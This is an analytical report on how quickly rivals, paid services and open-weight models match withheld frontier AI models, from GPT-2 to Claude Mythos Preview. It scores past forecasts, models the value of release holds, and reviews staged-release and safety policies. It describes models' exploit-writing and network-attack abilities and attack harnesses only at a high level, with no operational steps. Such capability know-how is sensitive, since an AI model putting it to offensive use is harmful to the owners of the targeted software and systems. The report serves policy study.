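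A general score can also be a poor measure of the skill that matters. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot measured how well the model could write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model's 64-day lag on general tests is therefore weak evidence of how far it lags at writing exploits. It is also unclear how long the reduction will last, because anyone with the weights can train the model further.

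The method also leaves out the cost of running a model. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

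GLM-5.3 was already capable and cheap enough to be dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

People who can't afford powerful hardware wait longer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the best models within a year. Someone who has to run a model at home may therefore wait months after the first open-weight equivalent appears. The wait may be shorter for those willing to use a company's service. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights.

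### Distillation

Distillation can shorten the lag because it saves much of the work of writing training examples and finding out which ones help. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the good answers. This works best for skills that show in the stronger model's answers.

The developer also needs access to the stronger model. Almost all the lags above are for closed models that the public could use, so anyone could collect their answers. Outsiders can't collect answers from a withheld model, so if distillation accounts for much of the short lag, open-weight developers should take longer to match a withheld model than a public one. They could still learn from a public model that has part of the withheld model's skill, as GPT-5.5 had part of Mythos Preview's.

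Observers disagree about how much distillation contributes. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes how the argument grew during the autumn. Three US security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly acted against distillation by Chinese developers. Anthropic strengthened its defences, and for about two months Chinese developers released nothing that attracted much notice. Some observers concluded that these developers could not make progress without copying.

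The commentary rejects that conclusion because Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's design, and because Kimi K3.1 Pro improved further after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. Neither reason is conclusive. Moonshot has an interest in crediting its own design work, and a company can improve its design and distil at the same time. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an update of Kimi K3 with more training, so it could have benefited from answers that Moonshot had collected earlier.

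Raschka's figures count somewhat against the strongest claims about how much distillation shortens the lag. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. If copying were the main reason for the short lag, effective defences against it should have made the lag longer. However, this compares only two models, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how effective the defences were.

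### Adding a jump to the trend

The lag between open and closed models is hard to extrapolate because a single strong release by either group of developers can change it by months. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the trend in past lags and forecast that an open-weight model would match the best closed ones on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

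A safer calculation assumes that the usual lag stays constant and adds the size of any unusual jump. Suppose a closed model is J months ahead of the trend for closed models, and open-weight models usually follow that trend L months behind. The trend reaches the new model's level after J months, and open-weight models reach it L months later:

open-weight lag = J + L.

For Mythos Preview, Epoch AI estimated J at about seven months, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In its July study, AISI estimated L at four to seven months. The lags in the table start from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026.

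| Size of the jump (J) | Usual lag of 4 months | Usual lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months (November 2026) | 10 months (February 2027) |
| 7 months | 11 months (March 2027) | 14 months (June 2027) |
| 13 months | 17 months (September 2027) | 20 months (December 2027) |

The central estimate is therefore 11 to 14 months, and the full range is 7 to 20. The ends of the range are less likely than the middle, because both numbers would have to be extreme in the same direction to produce them. The result is also rough because J and L come from different sets of tests.

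The calculation is wrong if open-weight developers leave the old trend, which they might do by copying whatever produced the jump and making a similar jump themselves. Then J drops out and the lag is only L, which would have put an equivalent open-weight model between August and November 2026. This was a real possibility from the start, since other leading developers were pursuing the same general improvements.

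This appears to have happened for some skills, though not clearly for all. AISI found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the open-weight Kimi model equalled Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks five months after Mythos 5 came out. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with exploit-writing skills similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. Epoch AI's index, however, put GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview.

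The lag would also shorten if open-weight models improved faster, even if their developers copied nothing. The best closed score on Epoch AI's cyber index rose from 165 in April to 171 in September, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, open-weight models would go from GLM-5.3's score of 160 in August to 165 around the end of the year. The lag would then be about nine months, well below the central estimate.

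## How the forecasts compare with what happened

In the eleven cases from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview, no developer stated in its announcement how many months others would need to catch up. Most of the checkable predictions came from outsiders or from staff in interviews. The table gives lags in months from each announcement. Google's Parti, withheld a month after Imagen for similar reasons, shares Imagen's row.

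| Model, capability and date | Forecast, speaker and lag concerned | Rival lag | Access lag | Open-weight lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, text, February 2019 | OpenAI: withholding buys time (open-weight, implied). Howard: at least a couple of months (rival) | 3.5 or less | 6 or less | 6 | Both roughly right |
| GPT-3, text, May 2020 | OpenAI: cost will slow copying (open-weight, implied) | 7 | 14–15 | 26 (12–33 by other standards) | Right |
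| DALL-E 2, images, April 2022 | Brundage of OpenAI: others are catching up (rival, implied) | 1.5 or less | 3–4.5 | 4.5 | Right |
| Imagen, images, May 2022 | None | Unclear | Unclear | 11 | – |
| VALL-E, voices, January 2023 | None | Probably 0 | 0.6 | 21 or less | – |
| Voicebox, voices, June 2023 | None | 0 | 0 | About 16 | – |
| Sora, video, February 2024 | None | 3 | 4–5 | 9.5–12 | – |
| Voice Engine, voices, March 2024 | OpenAI: banks have time to drop voice checks (access, implied) | 0 | 0 | Unclear | Wrong |
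| o1, reasoning, September 2024 | None about o1. Cottier: open models are about a year behind in general (open-weight) | 2 or less | 2 | 4 | Far too long for o1 |
| Claude Opus 4, biology, May 2025 | Adler: "within months" (rival), "soon" (open-weight) | 2 or less | 2, with safeguards | 6–13 | Right but loose |
| Claude Mythos Preview, hacking, April 2026 | Several people, with numbers (all three lags) | Under 1 for finding flaws, about 4–5 for exploits | Under 1 for finding flaws, longer for exploits | 4–7 on some tests | Mixed |

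Only three of the eleven models had an explicit forecast specific to them: GPT-2, Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview. The count is two if "within months" is too vague to be a duration. Mythos Preview is the only model for which the developer's staff gave numbers, first in interviews and then in a company post in June.

The median rival lag was two months or less, the median access lag was two to three months, and the median open-weight lag was about ten months. Several of the dates are uncertain, especially those for VALL-E and Opus 4, so the true open-weight median could be anywhere from about 6 to 12 months, but even 6 months is much longer than the other two medians. A developer usually had more than half a year if it feared misuse by people with their own copy of a model, but very little time if it feared that a competitor would match it.

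The open-weight range in the Mythos row runs from the release of GLM-5.3 to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, because which model caught up first depends on the test. Even the later date is debatable, since neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest of AISI's new simulated networks.

Anthropic also made the access lag harder to measure by releasing a related model itself. According to *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, the company opened Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5's safeguards made it a poor substitute for Mythos Preview for anyone who wanted to attack software.

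### Two scores

A simple way to score a forecast is to divide the actual lag by the predicted one:

ratio = actual lag ÷ predicted lag.

A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact, 2 means others took twice as long as predicted, and 0.5 means they took half as long. If the forecast was a range, the predicted lag is its midpoint, so "six to 18 months" counts as 12. A forecast with only one limit, such as "within 18 months", has no midpoint, so it gets no ratio.

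The other score is whether the outcome fell inside the stated range. For both scores, the months in the next table run from the day of the forecast. The exceptions are the cost of labour in the first row and the o1 estimate, which runs from o1's announcement.

| Forecast | Predicted months | Actual months | Ratio | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University professor: work needed to copy GPT-2 | 1–2 | About 2 | 1.3 | Yes |
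| Howard: first copy of GPT-2 | 2 or more | 3.5 or less | – | Probably |
| Cottier's general estimate, applied to o1 | 12 | 4.3 | 0.4 | No range |
| Graham: releases like Mythos Preview, finding flaws | 6–18 | Under 1 | Under 0.1 | No, too long |
| Graham: the same, exploits and network attacks | 6–18 | 4–6.5 | 0.3–0.5 | Borderline |
| Stamos: open-weight models | About 6 | 4–7, on related skills | 0.7–1.2 | No range |
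| Clark: Chinese open-weight models | 18 or less | 4–7 | – | Yes |
| Amodei: other labs, finding flaws | 1–3 | Already happened | 0 | No, too long |
| Amodei: other labs, writing exploits | 1–3 | 3–4, partly projected | 1.5–2 | No, slightly short |
| Amodei: Chinese models | 6–12 | 3–6 | 0.3–0.6 | No, too long |

The Mythos scores are provisional. Stamos was talking about finding flaws, but no public test separates the best models on that skill, so that row uses results for exploits and network attacks instead. The figure for other labs' exploits comes partly from the trend in Epoch AI's index.

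Both scores depend heavily on which event each forecast is compared with. Reading the New York professor's words as a prediction of when the public could download GPT-2 gives a ratio of about 4 instead of 1.3. Graham was badly wrong about finding flaws but close to right about the harder skills.

The range score also favors vague forecasts. Clark would have been right if a Chinese equivalent had appeared at any time in the next year and a half, while Amodei's range for other labs was only two months wide. None of these forecasters said how confident they were, so nobody can tell whether they missed more often than they should have.

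Carlini's *Forecasting AI 2025 update* gives some reason to expect ranges like these to be too narrow. Carlini asked people for 90% ranges on questions about AI, such as what share of contestants the best system would beat in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it was. If people had judged their own uncertainty well, about nine in ten would have contained it. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

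### Forecasts that are still open

Two explicit forecasts about Mythos-class models have not yet reached their deadlines. In June, Anthropic forecast that "many" other companies would have such models in six to 12 months, a period that ends in June 2027. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested 18 American and Chinese models on finding flaws and carrying out attacks. In September, CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reported the firm's prediction that most of the 17 models other than Claude Mythos would reach its level within six months.

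Claude Mythos scored 80 and was the only model to complete an entire attack without human help. xAI's Grok-4.5 scored 49, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46. Booz Allen's forecast will be hard to evaluate because a finished model does not improve unless its developer trains it further. Presumably the forecast was about the models' successors.

Booz Allen also found that Claude Sonnet scored only 13 on its own but performed about as well as Mythos when connected to an attack harness, software that gives a model hacking tools and helps it stay on task and recover from failures. If a weak model with a good harness counts as equivalent to Mythos, the lag had already ended by September.

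The best way to handle an open forecast is to record the time that has passed as the minimum lag. Anthropic's midpoint was nine months and six have passed, so if the event has not happened yet, the ratio of actual to predicted lag will be at least about 0.7. Booz Allen's forecast has only an upper limit, so it has no ratio, and its minimum lag is the three months that have passed. These minimums rise every month until the event happens.

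Leaving out cases where no equivalent has appeared yet would make lags look too short, because short lags finish first. Suppose six developers each announce a model on 1 January, and equivalents take 3, 5, 7, 14, 18 and 20 months to appear. At the end of the year only the first three lags are known, and their average is 5 months. The true average is about 11. Counting the other three as 12 months each, the minimum they could be, raises the average to 8.5, which is still too low but much closer.

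In July, an analyst of the Mythos case who averaged only finished lags would have concluded that Mythos-class skills spread within weeks, because GPT-5.5 had ended the rival and access lags for finding flaws in under a month each. But Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. The open-weight lag was therefore still running after three and a half months, and should have been included in the average as at least that long.

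### Seven explanations, each with a bad fit

Each of the usual explanations for a short or long lag fits at least one case well and another badly.

| Explanation | A case it fits | A case it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap models spread faster | GPT-3 cost far more to train than GPT-2, and its open-weight lag was four times as long | VALL-E was cheap, but a clear open-weight equivalent took up to 21 months |
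| Published methods speed up copying | Stable Diffusion's basic design was public before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 | OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but R1 matched it in four months |
| Public data speed up copying | The Brown graduates rebuilt GPT-2's training text from public web pages | VALL-E's recordings came from a public collection |
| Sponsors speed up copying | Google paid for the first downloadable copy of GPT-2 | CoreWeave lent chips to EleutherAI, whose model was still too small to match GPT-3 |
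| Voluntary restraint slows spread | Several developers kept their versions of GPT-2 private in 2019 | Three large companies withheld voice cloning while ElevenLabs sold it |
| Leaks shorten the lag | Llama's leak probably ended GPT-3's lag by the strict standard | Stable Diffusion leaked only days before its planned release |
| Bigger jumps last longer | Open-weight models took over a year to match GPT-4 | o1 was a large advance in reasoning, and its lag was short |

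Training cost is the most useful of these for forecasting because anyone can estimate it in advance. But even among the cheaper models, a lower cost did not mean a shorter lag. Stable Diffusion cost about 12 times as much to train as a copy of GPT-2, yet it appeared sooner after the model it rivalled. Cost limits who can make a copy, but it is a much weaker guide to whether any of those people will want to make one or give it away.

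Shevlane treats a trained model roughly as the sum of code, data and computing power, all of which a copier needs. Rethink Priorities found that data and technical ideas were not significant bottlenecks for GPT-3. The same was broadly true of GPT-2 and the image models. If methods and data were available in nearly every case, they cannot explain why one lag lasted four months and another 26.

When the public gets a model depends more on developers' decisions to publish than on their ability to build it. Rethink Priorities identified nine GPT-3-like models that developers built before Meta's OPT-175B, and none of those developers made the weights widely accessible. Several companies had the capability long before most people could download such a model. Some of them wanted to sell access, so the delay is not clear evidence of voluntary restraint.

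Restraint is also fragile, because a single developer can end it. According to Shevlane, the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, came from nearly 500 organisations, more than half had only academic authors, and universities can seldom block a paper. In 2019 enough people cooperated to keep a full-size GPT-2 offline for some months, but two recent graduates could end that delay on their own.

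Moonshot tried a more limited form of restraint with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June, on AISI's three networks. It might have done better without the cut, and it may be worse at writing exploits in particular.

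Leaks are hard to include in any forecast. Rethink Priorities left theft and leaks by staff out of its study because they did not seem to have mattered for models like GPT-3. Llama leaked a few months after the study came out. There was little to study in 2022, so the omission was not necessarily careless, but the absence of past leaks is poor evidence that the next model will not leak.

The size of a model's capability jump failed its clearest test as a predictor of diffusion lag. Adding Mythos Preview's jump to the usual gap gave a central estimate of 11 to 14 months for open-weight models to match it. On some tests they took seven months or less, apparently because some of them made a similar jump. The longer estimate could still prove right on Epoch AI's index, where GLM-5.3 remained behind in the autumn.

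The open-weight lags seem to depend on when somebody who can afford to train an equivalent model also wants to publish it. For image models, Stability AI met both conditions within five months. Voice cloning was affordable from the start, but the best early rival sold its service and kept the model private. This account fits most of the cases, but it was easy to construct after the fact. With seven explanations and only eleven cases, an analyst can find some combination that fits almost everything, so the account should be tested on whether it predicts the next case.

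### Whether forecasters expect too little progress

The forecasts erred in both directions. Some of GPT-2's critics expected copies to be publicly available sooner than they were. Estimates from before R1 greatly overstated o1's lead. For Mythos Preview, Graham and Amodei mostly overestimated how long others would need, though Amodei slightly underestimated it for exploits.

The method of forecasting may explain part of this. People who estimated the cost and labour of copying GPT-2 tended to leave out the time it would take for somebody to start the work and then publish it. People who extrapolated from past gaps between open and closed models missed how quickly others could adopt a new, cheap method. But the evidence for a general bias in either direction is weak, because only three models have forecasts with usable ratios, and at least two of any three must err in the same direction.

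There are far more forecasts of AI progress in general than of diffusion lags. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored the previous 18 months of these general forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it.

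Todd's own forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to be 32% at the end of 2026. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% a year before that. Todd attributes the errors partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent acceleration would last. Todd based many of the forecasts on a pace halfway between the old and new ones, but the new pace continued.

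Researchers' expectations about mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

A different group of forecasters did considerably better. In the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on tests of programming and computer use. The one large miss was in hacking, the field in which Mythos Preview's forecasters had to estimate a lag. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 62% and models scored 82%.

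It is tempting to conclude that lag forecasts must be too long. But a lag is the difference between two dates:

lag = follower's date − leader's date.

Leaders and followers both speed up, so errors in predicting when each will reach a capability partly cancel in the predicted lag. For example, a forecaster might expect a leading developer to reach a capability in March 2027 and a follower to reach it in September 2027. If both get there nine months early, in June and December 2026, the predicted six-month lag is still exactly right. AISI's measurements fit this pattern. Between July and December 2026, the hacking skills of open-weight models rose, but the gap to closed models "broadly held".

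The errors cancel less when a developer has already announced its model, because the leader's date is then known and anyone who underestimates the followers will expect too long a lag. Todd's results therefore give some reason to doubt long forecasts made after an announcement, such as Graham's, but only indirectly, because Todd scored forecasts of the best result by any developer. A follower can improve faster than people expect and still take a long time to match a particular model, especially if it lacks chips or doesn't want to publish.

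Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies were the exception, in that they were slightly too optimistic about progress. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast for other labs' exploits fits this pattern, since the labs took somewhat longer than the one to three months he gave. The forecast for Chinese models does not, because they caught up on some tests in less than the predicted six months.

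### How little eleven cases can show

Ten dated open-weight lags would leave the typical lag very uncertain even if the cases were a random sample. A standard confidence interval for the median lag of all such models, at about 89% confidence, runs from the third-shortest to the third-longest of the ten, or from about 5 to 16 months. That range is of limited help to a developer choosing between a three-month and a twelve-month window.

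The explicit forecasts are less independent than they appear, because Stamos, Graham, Clark and Amodei were all predicting what would happen after the same model's release. A single surprise, such as GPT-5.5 arriving within weeks, therefore affects several scores at once. Amodei had also seen more of the evidence, since he spoke a month after Graham and Stamos.

The cases are also far from a random sample, because they are the ones that became public controversies. Shevlane found that three companies had quietly withheld models because of their risks. Google kept back a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, Microsoft a language model with 17 billion, and Facebook a poker program that could have helped people cheat online. None of the researchers involved gave Shevlane an interview, and there is no lag forecast for these models to compare with what happened.

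Leaving out such models probably makes the typical lag look shorter, though nobody knows by how much. Publicity was the strongest accelerator in the GPT-3 case, and few people try to copy a little-known model. If nobody ever builds an equivalent, there is no lag to record. But a company may never disclose that it already had an equivalent, which makes the recorded rival lags too long, also by an unknown amount.

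## Setting a release window when the lag is uncertain

A developer cannot determine from past cases how long the lag will be for a new model, and even careful forecasts have been off by several months. But a rough forecast is enough to give a range of possible lags, and the developer can then work out what each length of hold would achieve across that range.

### Expected months of protection

Let L be the lag in months, and let S(t) be the chance that L is longer than t months. S(t) is 100% on the day of the announcement and falls from then on. If the developer holds the model for T months, each month protects people only if no equivalent has appeared yet. The expected number of protected months is therefore the sum of S(t) over the hold:

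P(T) = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt.

Take an invented forecast with a median of six months and an 80% range of 3 to 12 months. A lognormal curve fits these numbers. It treats half the median and double the median as equally far from the middle, which suits a lag because a lag cannot be negative but can be very long. The formula is

S(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/6) / 0.54),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and 0.54 sets the spread. Anyone can check the result for a six-month hold by adding the chances at the middle of each month: 1.00 + 0.99 + 0.95 + 0.84 + 0.70 + 0.56, or about 5.0 protected months.

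| Length of hold | Expected protected months | Chance of no equivalent by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.9 | 90% |
| 6 months | 5.0 | 50% |
| 9 months | 6.1 | 23% |
| 12 months | 6.6 | 10% |
| No end date | 6.9 | – |

Extending the hold from six months to 12 adds only about 1.5 months of protection. Even an indefinite hold gives less than seven months on average, because others eventually catch up.

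### Defences that work only when finished

Expected protection is a good measure when defenders make steady progress, such as by patching one flaw after another. Other defences do little until they are complete. A bank that has moved half its customers off voice authentication still leaves the other half exposed. If such a task takes D months, the chance of finishing before an equivalent model appears is S(D), provided the developer holds the model for at least that long.

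In the example, a nine-month patching programme that helps only once it is complete has about a 23% chance of finishing in time. If the developer held the release for six months and then released without effective safeguards, that chance would fall to zero, because the release would come before the patching was complete. A developer who looked only at expected protection might choose six months without noticing this.

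If more staff cut the programme from nine months to six, its chance of success would rise from 23% to 50%, while extending the hold would not raise it at all. That is a strong reason to pay for repairs as well as for finding flaws, since slow patching was the main bottleneck in Project Glasswing. The length of the task is usually uncertain too, so the developer should average the chances of success for each possible length, weighted by how likely that length is. A programme equally likely to take six or 12 months would have a 30% chance of finishing in time, the average of 50% and 10%.

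The next table varies the forecast. All the figures are illustrations, and none describes a real model.

| Median lag (80% range), months | Protected months, 6-month hold | Protected months, 12-month hold | Chance a 9-month task finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (1.5 to 6) | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2% |
| 6 (4 to 9) | 5.4 | 6.3 | 10% |
| 6 (3 to 12) | 5.0 | 6.6 | 23% |
| 6 (2 to 18) | 4.7 | 6.7 | 32% |
| 12 (6 to 24) | 5.9 | 10.1 | 70% |

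The median lag matters much more than the spread. Greater uncertainty also makes short tasks less likely to finish in time and long tasks more likely. When the range widens from 4–9 months to 2–18 months, the chance for a four-month task falls from 90% to 68%, while the chance for a nine-month task rises. A developer who is unsure of the lag should therefore do the quick, essential repairs first.

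### The cost of waiting

Delay also harms people who would have used the model well. Bernardi and colleagues call this the use-misuse trade-off. In their example, restricting a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist but would also hinder students and scientists working on diseases. Defenders can be among those harmed. When OpenAI limited the hacking abilities of Astra, a model it announced in 2026, it acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

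Suppose each month of delay costs legitimate users a fraction c of what a protected month is worth. The net value of a hold, measured in protected months, is

P(T) − c × T.

If c is one half, a six-month hold in the main example is worth 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0, and a 12-month hold is worth only about 0.6. The best fixed date is when S(T) falls to c, because holding for another month after that loses more than it is likely to protect. That date is six months if c is one half, about 8.6 months if c is a quarter, and 12 months if c is a tenth.

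Nobody can measure c precisely, but a developer can lower it by giving defenders early access. Early access also shortens the defenders' task, so a hold that allows selected access can reasonably last longer than one that excludes everyone.

Holding a model until a fixed date adds no protection once an equivalent appears. In the example, an average of 5.4 months of a 12-month hold fall after that point. The developer could instead promise to release the model when an equivalent appears or after 12 months, whichever comes first. Protection would stay at 6.6 months, the average wait would fall from 12 months to 6.6, and the net value at c = one half would rise from 0.6 to 3.3.

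That calculation assumes that the developer notices an equivalent model at once and that releasing a second one adds no harm. But a rival may keep its model private, as DeepMind did with Gopher, and a cheaper or easier-to-use tool can increase misuse even when a similar one exists. The promise also changes what competitors could gain by releasing first.

### From past cases to a forecast

The developer first has to choose the lag that matches the threat, and this choice can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. In the cases from GPT-2 to Mythos Preview, the median open-weight lag was about ten months and the median access lag was two to three. With the same proportional spread as in the example, a nine-month task has about a 58% chance of finishing within the lag if the median is ten months, and about a 2% chance if it is three. The second figure is the relevant one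 for a developer worried about attackers who could rent a service.

The developer starts from the lags in past cases and adjusts for the size of the model's jump, which should usually produce two scenarios. For Mythos Preview, the predicted lag was 11 to 14 months if open-weight developers followed the old trend, and four to seven months if they made the same jump. Averaging the two gives a lag of about nine months, which neither scenario made likely. Someone who thought the scenarios equally likely would have given a nine-month task roughly an even chance of finishing before open-weight models caught up.

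The forecast needs regular revision. In the main example, if six months pass without an equivalent appearing, the chance that the lag will exceed nine months rises from 23% to 45%, which is S(9) divided by S(6). Other news, such as a strong new model from a competitor that usually publishes its weights, may lower the estimate.

A developer's plans also affect the lag, since publicity encourages imitation and public access makes distillation easier. Forecasters should therefore estimate the lag separately for each plan.

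### The forecasters OpenAI consulted on GPT-4

OpenAI used forecasters to study the risk of racing, rather than a diffusion lag, before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes "acceleration risk", the risk that a release could speed up AI development, spread bad norms and push competitors to lower their safety standards. OpenAI recruited people with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect measurable signs of this risk.

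The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch more quietly than GPT-3's would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because of the same worry, and it launched without the further delay. The system card gives the direction of the predicted effects but not their size, so readers cannot weigh the benefit of another six months against the drawbacks. It also reports that recent launches had shown that quiet publicity has limited effect when people can easily try a new capability. This fits GPT-3, whose early users made it famous.

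Comparing plans this way is still a sound method for forecasting the lag. The developer would ask the forecasters how likely an open-weight equivalent is within three, six and 12 months under each plan, and their answers would give three points on S(t). OpenAI called its approach experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

### Publishing a forecast that others can check

A published forecast gives defenders a deadline and lets others learn from the result. It should state the lag, the test for an equivalent model, the dates and the probabilities. For Mythos Preview, a forecast with the same spread as the main example might have given a 10% chance that an open-weight model would complete AISI's 32-step company network test in at least three of ten attempts by 7 July 2026, a 50% chance by 7 October 2026 and a 90% chance by 7 April 2027.

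A model that succeeds on only 15% of attempts would still pass the test about 18% of the time by luck, and the risk of a false match grows as more models take it. More attempts, or a second test on different networks, would reduce this risk. An outside body such as AISI should run the test, because the developer has a commercial interest in when its hold ends.

Competitors would learn from a published forecast that someone expects them to catch up, but they already learned most of what they need to know from the announcement of the capability. Defenders benefit more from the forecast than competitors do. In the main example, a software company choosing between a three-month partial repair and a nine-month full one would learn that the partial repair has a 90% chance of finishing in time and the full one has a 23% chance.

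### Stages that wait for events

A date chosen in advance may arrive before anyone is ready, or long after the hold has stopped helping. A developer can instead say what must happen before each stage begins, and set a date on which to review the plan if it has not happened. An invented plan for a model skilled at hacking might look like this:

| Next stage | Event that starts it | Review date if it has not happened |
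|---|---|---|
| Vetted security professionals get access | Software makers have patched 80% of the serious flaws found in the first month | Month 3 |
| The public gets access with safeguards | Outside testers spend an agreed number of hours without getting past the safeguards | Month 6 |
| Many more defenders get access, with help for repairs | An open-weight model passes the published equivalence test | None, since the event can happen at any time |

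In the last row, an equivalent model is a reason to help defenders faster, which a developer can do without weakening the safeguards for everyone else. The review dates matter because the awaited event may never happen, or may happen only after the wait has done too much harm.

OpenAI tied the timing of Astra's release to events. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then announced that the model met the company's Critical threshold for hacking, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A small group that protects critical infrastructure, including the US government, got access to its full hacking abilities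 first. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI would expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while limiting misuse.

In November 2026, Anthropic combined a condition with a date. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which had fallen short of its own standard (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026; Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). CyberScoop's headline describes a six-week delay to the release, while Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks to training. Dario Amodei said the company might extend the delay if its safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. A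 minimum period followed by a review is a good design because it gives staff time to work without promising a release at the end.

These stages begin well before a model's public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal use and external release, with different protections for each. Anthropic likewise limited its own staff's use of a new model while it strengthened monitoring.

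Both companies made wider access depend mainly on their own safeguards, and neither announced a condition based on how much defenders had repaired. OpenAI had said that such models should help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them, but a well-calibrated model can be ready while most of the flaws are still unfixed. If the safeguards work, a public release gives attackers little help, and defenders have until an equivalent model without safeguards arrives. The lag forecast is then more useful to defenders than to the developer choosing a release date.

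"The right calibration" is also hard for an outsider to check. Anthropic has partly solved this by giving outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators could confirm that a condition had been met if the company wrote it down precisely beforehand.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some company policies already make safeguards or delays depend on what competitors do. One clause in the table comes from OpenAI's Charter, an older statement of principles, and concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.

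| Policy | Situation | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | A safety-conscious project is close to building AGI first | Stop competing and help it |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own required safeguards, under conditions |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | Anthropic has a significant lead | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, while the lead lasts |
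| The same | All close competitors can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| The same | A competitor adopts a better measure that Anthropic could afford | Make a serious effort to match it, without promising to delay |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for lowering safeguards in response to a rival's model. The company must rigorously confirm that the model exists and lacks comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

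Under the framework, when OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce that judgment publicly, so a rival's release could affect a decision without anyone outside the company noticing. This clause may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework.

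Anthropic's policy depends more directly on the lag. The clauses in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) about its own lead and about competitors' strong safety measures cover only "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. When Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant" in months. If Anthropic expected a rival to have such a model in four months, it could honour the promise or treat it as expired, and outsiders would have no basis for objecting.

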